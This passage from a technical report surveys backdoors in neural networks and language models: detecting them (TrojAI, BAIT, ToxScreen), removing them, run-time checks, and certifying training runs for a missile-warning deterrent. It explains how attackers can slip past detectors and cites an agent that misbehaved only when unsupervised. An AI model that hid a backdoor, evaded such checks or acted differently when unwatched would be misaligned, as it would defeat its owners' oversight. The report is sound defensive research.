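The score is the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. But an owner needs to know how many backdoored networks get past the detector at the cut-off he chooses. He can estimate this from the score if he assumes that the suspicion ratings of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a detector that scores 0.93 catches about 67% of backdoored networks when the cut-off is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

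A state can tolerate more false alarms than most buyers would, because it needs only one warning network and can train another if the first looks suspicious. If it discards half of all clean networks, the same detector catches about 98% of the backdoored ones. A detector that scores 0.72 catches about 21% when few false alarms are allowed and about 80% when half of the clean networks are discarded. The 98% is the least certain of these numbers, because it depends on the few backdoored networks that look cleanest, and real ratings may not follow a bell curve at that extreme.

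TrojAI at first scored detectors on the probability they gave that a network was backdoored. A probability would have been more useful to an owner than a ranking, but the detectors were poorly calibrated and often classified a network correctly with the wrong degree of confidence. Teams also learned to avoid extreme probabilities because the scoring penalised confident mistakes heavily. The programme eventually switched to the ranking score.

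### Language models that repeat a fixed sentence

The perfect score on large language models, the highest in the table, is weak evidence because the round had only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors and the detector caught all six, the true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. A set phrase in the prompt made the model produce a set response, and fine-tuning had made the model memorize both phrases so thoroughly that they appeared in its output even without the full trigger. For example, one trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model with this backdoor would complete "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer".

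The winning tool, BAIT, from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, searches for the response instead of the trigger. When a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence makes the next one almost certain. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. Across 125 language models, including three closed ones from OpenAI, its average score was 0.98. Existing search methods that the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

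BAIT only works if the planted response is fixed. The test team later built models that answered a question correctly and then advertised an invented product that suited the question, so the wording was different every time. A rival who needs a calm and plausible wrong answer would probably build a model more like these.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They are thinking of triggers such as an abstract concept or a turn in the conversation, which are much harder to search for than a set phrase, so their conclusion doesn't contradict the perfect score.

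### When the inspector knows only what she fears

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) put the inspector in a position closer to a state's. She has the model's weights and knows which behaviour worries her, but she has no training data or clean copy of the model, and she doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it might be. To test what she could achieve, the researchers built about 800 backdoored language models from six public ones with 1 to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone or disparage a particular person.

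The methods that adjust a prompt step by step, much as trigger inversion adjusts a patch, never found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it. This is probably because many strings have that effect and nothing steers the search towards the one the attacker chose.

A much cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts to measure how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. They claim in their abstract that this look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", which is more than these figures show.

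They also gave the look-up two advantages that a real inspector would not have. The list always contained the trigger, and they inserted every candidate at the position in the prompt where the model had been trained to respond to the trigger. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. An inspector could instead try the whole vocabulary, using about five times as many prompts. But to find a two-token trigger, she would have to test 16 billion pairs, which at 150 prompts each is about 2.5 trillion prompts. Longer phrases would take too many prompts to find unless part of the phrase had some effect on its own.

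Even when the trigger is on the list of candidates, it may not stand out. In one Llama model with 8 billion weights, the planted trigger produced harmful answers 97% of the time, but the median random token also did so 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label dangerous messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe. In two other cases, the real trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. An inspector with such results can't tell which candidate the attacker chose, or whether there was an attacker. She can still reject the model, because a network that almost any random token can mislead is unfit for a deterrent, whatever the cause.

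Hughes and colleagues propose separating triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing a behaviour such as refusal. A planted trigger seems to bypass the part of the network that normally produces refusals, and the interaction weakens. Discarding every candidate that left the interaction above 80% of its usual strength removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the cut-off needs testing on new models, since the paper gives it as 70% in the methods section and uses 80% in the results.

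Most of the models had learned their backdoor from data that was 10% poisoned, a far larger share than attackers have needed in other experiments. A careful attacker would use less. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that detection depends strongly on this share, so their success rates may not hold against such an attacker.

### Triggers that are ideas, and secret loyalties

A trigger can be a concept, in which case no token look-up will find an exact trigger because none exists. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama model, using various ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of prompts. The model had apparently learned something like "prominent American politician". This breadth can help an inspector, who would not need to guess the attacker's exact choice to notice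 that something was wrong.

Auditors have begun to worry about secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves the interests of a particular person or group. The closest example in *ToxScreen* is a set of models that disparaged a named businessman when he came up, with no special word in the prompt. The strongest of these backdoors worked in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and caused the same behaviour in at most 3% of other prompts. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, because a defender who doesn't already suspect the right person has few clues to the trigger.

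An auditor could ask the model about a long list of names and compare the tone of its answers. That is feasible for public figures and rival states, but harder if the loyalty shows only in certain circumstances, such as a crisis between two countries. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers will depend on the model's awareness of its situation, but they did not test any. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which an AI agent acted maliciously only when it inferred that no human was supervising it. Researchers cited in *ToxScreen* found that some compromised models admit to having been modified if asked in the right way, but an auditor can't count on that with a model that a hostile state has prepared.

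Side effects can also reveal a backdoor. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, some backdoored models' scores differed from those of clean models by up to 10 percentage points, while their scores on three other standard tests barely changed. But the comparison used a clean model trained on the same data, and the inspector in this scenario doesn't have one.

### Removing a backdoor

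Once the inspector has reconstructed a trigger, she can train it away by adding it to ordinary inputs, giving them the correct labels and training the network a little further. The Purdue and Massachusetts team did this with triggers it had reconstructed in text classifiers and reduced the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Another of the team's methods reduced the rate to 0.26% on image classifiers, with little loss of accuracy.

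Removing an unknown trigger is much harder. TrojAI scored these attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (*s*₀ − *s*₁)/*s*₀ × *a*₁/*a*₀

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after treatment, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If treatment cuts the success rate from 90% to 30% while accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.63.

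For large language models, a general-knowledge test called MMLU replaced accuracy, and the best fidelity by late December 2024 was 0.52, from an entry that left the trigger working 66% of the time. The entry that weakened the trigger most still left it working 41% of the time, and its models scored 25% on MMLU. Guessing would give the same score on a test with four possible answers, so the entry had destroyed the models without removing the backdoors. The third-best entry had the same name as the sample program that NIST provides as a template.

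Fidelity also overstates how well a treatment protects a deterrent. A treatment that halves the trigger's success rate gets half the full score, but a rival who can send the trigger several times loses little if each attempt works half as often. And only someone who has the trigger can measure *s*₁, so an owner who has treated a suspect model has no way to tell whether the treatment worked.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove triggers either. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which triggered behaviour survived the standard methods. They also describe an experiment in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of the text for a model's initial training. Three of the four kinds of payload were still measurable after the usual later training. The fourth, which disabled safety refusals, did not persist as strongly.

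Hughes and colleagues removed parts of the network, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small region while general ability is spread out. The theory held for backdoors that switch off refusals. Removing half the attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, reduced the trigger's average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer reduced it to 7%. In both cases the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score.

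Cutting away parts of the network failed against backdoors that change the tone of an answer. Cutting half the network lowered the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but MMLU fell from 58% to 44%. Cutting 90% reduced the models to guessing on MMLU, yet the trigger now worked 61% to 81% of the time. Damage to a network can evidently ruin its general performance before it disables the backdoor.

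Reese and colleagues point out that treatment nearly always reduces a network's accuracy, and a clean network loses that accuracy for no benefit. For a warning network this means more missed launches or more false alarms. If a network is suspect, an owner who trained it himself would usually do better to retrain from scratch, with fresh random numbers and better-guarded data, than to treat it.

### An attacker who has the detector too

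The scores in the table are for backdoors that the test team chose. A rival can study the detectors before designing his own backdoor, since NIST released its practice networks to the public and several of the research teams have published their code.

The simplest way for a supplier to use them is to train the backdoored network repeatedly from different random numbers, run the detector on each version and deliver one that passes. If the detector catches 95% of the backdoors that the supplier's training produces, and the results are independent, this takes 20 attempts on average. That is a trivial expense for a small network, and the owner can then infer nothing from the 95% catch rate about the network it receives.

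A more skilled attacker can remove the property that a detector relies on. The Purdue and Massachusetts team did this to its own method. It found that trigger inversion succeeds because backdoored networks tend to respond even to slightly wrong versions of a trigger, which gives the search a broader target. The team then designed a training method that removes this advantage, and the searches no longer found the backdoors, which still worked. Weight analysis has the same weakness in principle, since an attacker can adjust the weights until their summary numbers look ordinary.

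A detector's average score can hide how much its performance depends on the attack. While preparing a round of malware filters, the test team tried an existing detector that scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks, so an attacker who had seen both scores would know to use that one.

Evading detection has drawbacks for the attacker. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave like the original, both internally and in their outputs, whenever the trigger was absent. An attacker might do this to escape detectors that look for differences from the original. The added constraint roughly doubled the computing power needed. Backdoors that disable refusals mostly failed under it, with an average success rate of 9% compared with 39% for ordinary ones. Those that change the tone of an answer still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding runs on the largest model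 tested, whose general abilities collapsed. Nobody has tested how the constraint would affect a backdoor that makes a model stay silent.

An owner can make it harder for a supplier to rehearse against his detector by keeping it secret and training it on backdoored networks that he never releases. He should also tell suppliers as little as possible about why a network failed. The TrojAI teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, and the test team worried that they would gradually fit their software to the hidden networks by trial and error, so it held back another set of networks to check for this. A supplier who can resubmit after every rejection can learn about the owner's detector in the same way. Secrecy won't help much if the secret detector relies on the same traces as the published ones, because a backdoor designed to leave none of those traces would escape both.

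Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use, check where the model and its data came from, filter inputs while it runs and keep monitoring its behaviour. They report that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories has not uncovered any coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary software, but a state planning to disable a rival's deterrent would have no reason to put its backdoor in a public repository, and it would want to test the backdoor against these detectors first.

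## Making a trigger harmless without finding it

Two papers from 2024 prove that an owner can sometimes make a trigger harmless without knowing whether the model contains one. One shows how to get trustworthy answers from an untrusted model, and the other how to check each input as it arrives. Either method could support a certificate that any trigger present would have no effect. But the first works only for tasks with a simple mathematical structure, and the second only if the triggering input occurs by chance. Missile warning probably meets neither condition.

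### Correcting a program that is often wrong

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, build on self-correction, a technique from the 1980s. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Their first example is a program that should add and subtract whole numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with three-digit numbers 999 + 1 is 0. To add 412 and 305, the owner picks a random number, say 650, and asks three other questions:

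1. What is 412 + 650? The right answer is 62, after wrapping around.
2. What is 305 − 650? The right answer is 655.
3. What is 62 + 655? The right answer is 717.

The random number cancels out, so the last answer is the sum he wanted. The probability that all three answers are right is 0.85³, or about 61%. That is worse than the 85% he gets by asking directly, but if the direct question gets a wrong answer, repeating it gets the same one. A new random number changes the questions, so he can repeat the procedure and take the majority answer. Even if all the wrong results agree, they make up only about 39% of the results in the long run. The majority is wrong about 1% of the time after 101 repetitions, and less than once in a million after 501.

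This simple version protects against random errors but not against an attacker, because the first question still contains 412. An attacker could make the program's answer one too high whenever the first number in an addition is 412. That would spoil only one addition in a thousand, but the majority answer would be 718. Each question must therefore look, on its own, like a randomly drawn input, so that an attacker can't corrupt the questions that matter without making the program visibly inaccurate.

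### What the method guarantees

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make triggers harmless without finding them for tasks that are nearly linear, meaning that the correct output is close to a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and *x*\* is the input that needs an answer.

1. The owner picks a random point *x* from all possible inputs.
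2. He draws a line from *x*\* through *x* and picks a second point *x*′ on it. He favours the far end of the line by just enough to make *x*′, taken alone, a random input too.
3. He asks the model for its answers at *x* and *x*′. A linear function rises or falls steadily along a line, so these two answers determine what the answer at *x*\* should be.
4. He repeats this with many other lines and takes the median result.

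The owner never feeds *x*\* to the model, so a trigger in *x*\* can't activate the backdoor. Averaging over noisy copies of an input is weaker because the copies all lie close to the original, where an attacker can corrupt every answer the model gives.

The number of questions doesn't grow with the size of the input, and the owner needs no correct examples. But working back from distant points to *x*\* magnifies small errors. For an input of *n* numbers, the model must be about 20*n* times as accurate on at least 99% of inputs as the owner needs the answer to be. That factor is 120 for six numbers and 20 million for a million pixels. The attacker can still put the answer anywhere within the remaining margin of error. A refined version magnifies errors somewhat less and prevents him from shifting the average answer, but it needs some correct examples and assumes that the noise in them is harmless.

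The same method works for polynomials, which also contain squares, products or higher powers of the inputs. The owner takes more points on each line and fits a curve through them. The errors grow much faster, by a factor of 4(80*nd*²)^*d* in the proof, where *n* is the number of inputs and *d* is the highest power. For six inputs and *d* = 2, that is about 15 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that errors must grow steeply with *d* in a closely related problem, so a better proof probably wouldn't help much.

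For yes-or-no questions about inputs made of bits, the method uses parities. A parity indicates whether an even or odd number of certain bits are on, and any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities. A function is Fourier-heavy if every parity it uses has at least some minimum weight *τ*. The owner queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates the weights himself from correct examples. If the model is accurate, a backdoor can't remove a heavy parity or add a false one, so he almost certainly gets the same list whether or not the model has a backdoor. The listed parities and his estimated weights give him a complete clean model.

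Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, and rules that depend on only a few bits. The suspect model's error rate must be no more than (*τ*/12)². For a tree with up to five questions, *τ* is 1/16, so the model can err on at most about one input in 37,000. For a tree with up to ten questions, the limit is about one in 38 million.

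These guarantees cover every backdoor, including undetectable ones. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the owner can test. The assumptions he must take on trust are about the task, so he would be certifying something about missiles and radar rather than about his supplier. Every theorem makes one severe assumption of this kind, that all possible inputs are equally likely.

### Whether a military judgement has this structure

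Some radar calculations are very nearly linear, such as predicting an object's position a few seconds ahead from six numbers, its present position and velocity in three dimensions. But a programmer can write that formula in a few lines, so it doesn't require a neural network.

Classifying the track is harder. A filter for false tracks, such as the Northrop Grumman software, switches abruptly from "false" to "real" at some boundary, which neither a linear function nor a simple polynomial does. A shallow decision tree might work if engineers first turned the measurements into yes-or-no facts. But if five questions were enough to classify a track, the owner could build the tree himself and read it.

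At the other extreme, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that self-correction has no advantage over training a new model for tasks without structure, because it takes about as much data. The method is therefore useful for tasks regular enough to correct but too complicated to write down or learn efficiently from examples. They show that such tasks exist, for instance some rules for *n* bits that depend on only about log *n* of those bits, but nobody has identified a military one.

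Self-correction looks especially unsuitable for deciding whether an attack is real. It needs a rule that connects the answer for one case to the answers for random other cases. Algebra provides that rule for sums, but nobody knows how to use the answers for a thousand random satellite images to work out whether this morning's image shows an attack. If every combination of pixel values is equally likely, a random image is also just static, and a network's answers about static are worthless. The theorems also allow the true answers to differ from the simple formula on a small share of inputs. Attacks are so rare that they could all fall within that share, and the corrected answer would then be free of the rival's influence but still wrong during an attack.

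*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents a system that automatically discovers suitable rules, including one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function found in many neural networks. That rule could correct a faulty implementation of the sigmoid, but not a backdoor, which is in the network's learned weights. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families of real-world tasks have the structure these rules require.

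### Checking each input as it arrives

An owner could also leave the model unchanged and try to recognise a trigger when someone sends it. This is easier than certifying the model in advance, because the owner then has the trigger to examine. In the 2022 proofs by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the inspector has the model but no triggering input.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both agree on a family of models, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The attacker knows the defender's method, and the defender can read the whole model she receives.

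1. The attacker picks an honest model from the family and the mix of inputs it will meet.
2. Chance draws one input from that mix to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model from the family. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger and may differ from the honest model on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. She has to say which.

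If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on *ε* and on the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This dimension measures how flexible a family of models is by the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

For example, the set of all models that receive one number and answer yes if it is above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. For any single input, one cut-off gives yes and another gives no, but for two different inputs, no cut-off gives yes to the smaller and no to the larger. Models that answer yes between two cut-offs have a VC dimension of 2, because they can't answer yes, no, yes to three inputs in increasing order. For common types of neural network, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so it can reach the millions.

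Christiano and colleagues proved that the defence works when *ε* is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. To check an input, the defender draws a batch of random inputs, labels them with the answers of the model she was given, and trains a fresh model on them. She repeats this with new batches and rejects the input if most of the fresh models disagree with the original model's answer to it.

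The batches must be small enough that most contain no altered inputs, since a fresh model trained on a clean batch can't pick up the backdoor. They must also be large enough to teach the task, and a more flexible family of models needs more examples. Both conditions can hold only if altered inputs are rare. For a family with a VC dimension of a million, the constants in the proof give the defender 99% confidence if the attacker alters fewer than about one input in 1.5 billion. The crude 64-bit backdoor alters one in 18 quintillion, which is well within that limit.

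The learning method in the proof takes far too long to run on a large model. The defence is feasible for any family that has a feasible learning method guaranteed to work, but nobody has such a guarantee for neural networks in general. An owner could still use ordinary training and take the vote, but would have no guarantee that the defence works.

### Where feasible checking fails and where it works

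No feasible check works for every model. The proof assumes, as Kalavasis and colleagues did for their scrambled networks, that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. It uses an honest model whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which produces every answer except the one for the trigger and reveals nothing about that answer. He then adds the opposite answer for the trigger and obfuscates the result. Even with both the model and the trigger, the defender can do no better than guess whether the model's answer to the trigger is the honest one.

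The honest model in this proof is also obfuscated, and its answers follow no pattern that anyone could learn. Training could not have produced a warning network unless its answers followed learnable patterns, so the result leaves open whether such networks can be defended. It does mean that a guarantee for them would have to rely on more than their size.

Decision trees are an exception. A tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A leaf's depth is the number of tests on the way to it. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth 20 receives about one input in a million. The defender runs the tree and rejects any input that reaches too deep a leaf.

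To see why this works, suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the cut-off is 20 questions. In an honest tree, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs get that deep. If the trigger ends at depth *a* in the honest tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*), because every input with the same answers as the trigger to those questions ends at the same two leaves. If a backdoor alters fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, *a* + *b* must therefore be more than 40. The trigger was chosen at random, so *a* is almost certainly below 20, which puts *b* above 20, where the check catches it.

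This needs no training and takes no longer than running the tree once. But in a system that processes one input per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 86 alarms a day, and operators would have to look at each one.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it examines how the model reached its answer. They hope to find others, but an inspector can't simply extend the idea by watching every part of a model for activity that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives a wrong answer on exactly one input, even though every possible combination of signals reaches each of its parts on at least an eighth of random inputs. An inspector watching those parts would notice nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

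### When the attacker picks the trigger

All of these positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has settled on the honest model. Christiano and colleagues show why, using a family of models that each answer yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knows the trigger in advance can pick an honest model that answers yes only to the trigger, and a backdoored model that answers yes only to some other random input. Whether the defender receives the backdoored model with the trigger or the honest model with a random input, she sees a model that answers yes to one random input, and a different random input to which it answers no. The two cases look identical, so even unlimited computing power can't help her, although the VC dimension of this family is only 1.

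A rival can fit the trigger to the honest model, which has the same effect as fitting the honest model to the trigger. Suppose an honest warning network has learned to recognise launches of a rare new missile, and the backdoor removes only that ability. When the missile appears, the backdoored network reports no launch. The defender trains fresh networks on batches of ordinary images, which contain almost no launches of this kind, so they also report no launch and the vote confirms the wrong answer. A decision tree with the same backdoor would lack the deep branch for the new missile, so the depth check would find nothing either.

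A real rival influences what the sensors record, because he decides when to attack and with which missiles. He may also be able to add a secret pattern to the data feed, as in the random-feature backdoor, which produces inputs outside the ordinary mix. A random trigger would be a fair model only of a rival who had no such influence.

The two papers make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker:

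| | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the triggering input | The attacker | Chance |
| Who picks the task and the mix of inputs | Nature | The attacker |
| Access to the model | Questions and answers only | The whole model |
| Correct examples from another source | Needed in some versions | Not needed |
| What the defender gets | An answer the attacker can't steer beyond a set margin | A verdict on whether this input is a trigger |
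| Where a feasible defence is proved | Nearly linear, nearly polynomial and Fourier-heavy tasks | Families that are feasible to learn, and decision trees |

For a deterrent, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume the more realistic attacker, since the rival will choose his moment and his trigger. They also assume that nature sets the task, which is less safe because the rival designs the missiles that the network has to recognise. Christiano and colleagues cover a wider range of models, but only against an attacker who can't choose his trigger. Neither paper offers a guarantee for an image-classifying neural network when the rival can choose the trigger.

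### Run-time checks and blind retraining in practice

Recent experiments on real networks come without such guarantees. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common method for speeding up large language models, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The chance that the large model accepts a token is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. A small model without the backdoor can't predict the planted response, so the large model rejects more tokens when the trigger is active. *SpecGuard* uses this increase as an alarm, which needs no extra run of the large model. It reports strong detection of individual triggering queries in tests with four backdoors and models of up to 32 billion weights from three families.

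It also proves a trade-off between how effective a backdoor is and how well it stays hidden from this check. A backdoor that makes the AI withhold a launch would be harder to catch, because an output of "no launch" gives the check only a token or two to work with, while a long planted response gives it many. A supplier who provides both models could also put the same backdoor in each. *SpecGuard* examines poisoned draft models and proposes countermeasures.

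Blind retraining on clean data takes the fewest resources, but *TARE* (2026) found that the outcome depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. After the same retraining, triggers still worked 1.5% of the time in networks backdoored with BackdoorBench, a public test suite, but 36.9% of the time in networks the researchers had backdoored themselves. Against a second attack in that suite, retraining and two other treatments failed in all eight training runs. *TARE* attributes such differences to how intensively the network was trained on the poisoned data, which an owner who bought the finished network can't know.

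Christiano and colleagues suggest giving the defender more information about where the model came from. In their impossibility proof, a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the model's. They think access to the whole training process, including the data, might likewise be enough to expose a trigger in a model that nobody can understand from its weights.

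## Certifying the training process instead of the model

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor by inspecting its finished weights may still be able to show how the model was trained. If the owner can prove that the trainer followed an agreed recipe exactly, the main remaining danger is that the recipe itself plants a backdoor, most likely through poisoned training data. Programmers have faced a similar problem with ordinary software since the 1980s and have a partial solution.

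### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that someone can read every line of the source code and still miss a backdoor in the machine code. His attack went as follows:

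1. He changed the source code of a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that only he knew.
2. He made another change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this altered source code once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both changes from the source code.

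From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source code with the installed compiler got another tampered compiler, and every login program it compiled accepted Thompson's password. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and added that the same trick in a chip's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

In 2005, David Wheeler, a software security researcher, published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. To use it, an owner who suspects compiler A needs A's source code and a compiler B for the same programming language, written by someone else.

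1. He compiles A's source code with B. The resulting machine code differs from the installed A, because B translates in its own way, but it should behave the same.
2. He uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. He compares the result with the installed A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, then A and the compiler from step 1 both follow A's source code, so they produce the same output from the same input and the files match exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the files differ unless B contains the same backdoor. The method can still work if B has many other faults. Wheeler proved this in his 2009 doctoral thesis and applied the method to GCC, a compiler widely used in industry. The method also exposed a backdoor deliberately placed in a small compiler. A match shows only that the machine code follows from the source code, so someone still has to read the source code.

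### Why two honest training runs disagree

Training resembles compiling in that it turns data and code into weights. But two training runs usually produce different weights even if they use the same data, code and random numbers. Computers round every result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 if the computer adds first, and to 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so the differences grow.

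Wheeler's method handles a similar problem. His two versions of compiler A also differ in their bits, but they behave identically, so compiling once more removes the difference. Two networks from training runs that round differently don't behave quite identically, and no further step makes them match. An inspector who finds small differences in every weight therefore can't easily tell rounding from tampering.

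The owner can avoid this by fixing the order of every operation, which makes training slower. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call replicable training runs a promising direction that needs more research. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had already developed a method in 2024. Their trainer computes with extra digits and records which way it rounded the borderline cases, so that a checker can round them the same way. They got identical weights on three models of Nvidia graphics processor, for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. A missile-warning network might well be no larger than these. By Wheeler's reasoning, however, the processors should come from different makers, because a single maker could have put the same flaw in all three.

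### What the recipe has to fix

In a verified training run, the owner must be able to check every choice the trainer makes. The main tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file and used to identify it. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash. An owner who records the files' hashes before training starts can later show that nobody swapped the files.

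| Item | What the owner fixes | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every example and label, and the order of their use | Add, drop or relabel examples |
| Code | The training program, the libraries it uses and the compilers | Alter the weights during the run |
| Hardware | The type of processor, its built-in software and the order of arithmetic | Alter results out of sight of any program, or blame a mismatch on rounding |
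| Random numbers | The source of the numbers and the rule for using them | Hide a backdoor in the starting weights |
| Final file | The hash of the approved weights | Swap in a different model after approval |

Hashes are less helpful during the training run because the weights change at every step, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable reference to check against. They suggest storing some or all of the details of each step, including the weights, the data and the random seeds, but expect this to create major storage problems. A small network need not have these problems. At four bytes per weight, 100,000 snapshots of a network with 10 million weights take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one disk. The same number of snapshots of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 200,000 terabytes.

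An inspector who has the snapshots can repeat selected steps and compare the results. But a trainer could plant a backdoor by editing the weights once, between two steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, an inspector who repeated 1,000 at random would have a 1% chance of catching the edit. For a deterrent, she should therefore repeat the entire run, on equipment that the trainer never touched. This doubles the computing bill, which is a minor expense for a small network.

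### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets an inspector verify a training run without repeating it or seeing the data and weights. The trainer publishes hashes of the data and the starting weights, then expresses every multiplication and addition of the run as an equation. In most such systems, software combines the equations into polynomials, which the inspector checks at a random point. Two different polynomials with no power higher than *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a billion and the inspector chooses from 2¹²⁸ points, a false claim passes this check with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁰.

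Such a proof also deals with Thompson's problem for the tools used in training. If a tampered compiler or chip produced the wrong weights, the trainer couldn't generate a valid proof for them. The owner only has to trust the description of the computation and the program that checks the proof, which several teams could write independently.

The trainer does most of the computation, and published proving times vary widely. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, Kaizen, needed 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for an image network with 10 million weights. The proof covered the whole run up to that step, was 1.6 megabytes in size, and took about 0.13 seconds to check. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that their system, zkDL, took less than a second per step for another network of the same size. The results are not directly comparable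 because the tests used different network designs and batch sizes. At those rates, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years with Kaizen and at most 28 hours with zkDL. A proof may therefore already be practical for a small warning network. A language model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger than either test network, and proving its full training is almost certainly impractical for now.

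A state that owns its data and weights doesn't need to keep them secret from its own inspectors, so repeating the training run will usually be simpler than using cryptographic proof. Cryptographic proof is more useful when a supplier wants to protect trade secrets, or when the owner wants to convince another state without showing it the model.

### Random numbers that nobody could choose

As the random-feature backdoor shows, a valid proof of training is not enough if the trainer chose the random numbers. A training program normally starts from a seed, a short number that a fixed procedure expands into all the random numbers the run needs. The owner therefore has to make sure that nobody could choose the seed, and can do so in several ways:

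- The inspector supplies the seed after the trainer has handed over the hashes of the data and code. This is the simplest option, but everyone then has to trust the inspector. If she reveals the seed too early, a data poisoner could tailor his examples to the starting weights.
- The trainer proves that he had no choice. He registers a secret key in advance, and a tool called a verifiable random function combines it with a later public number, such as a lottery draw. The result comes with a proof that it is the only seed this key and number allow.
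- The parties generate the seed jointly. Each picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are out, everyone reveals their number, and the seed is the sum. One honest participant is enough, because nobody can change a number after seeing the others. Manuel Blum described a protocol of this kind in 1981 for tossing a coin by telephone.

In the joint method, a participant who reveals last can work out the seed before revealing and refuse if he dislikes it. Restarts create a similar loophole, because long training runs often crash and a trainer who gets a new seed after every reported crash can discard the runs he dislikes. He would have practically no chance of getting the pattern behind the random-feature backdoor this way, but he could pick a run whose accidental weaknesses suited him, or one in which a backdoor from poisoned data escaped the owner's detector. The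 rules should therefore treat a refusal as a failed inspection and require a crashed run to resume from its last snapshot with the same seed.

### What a faithful run can still contain

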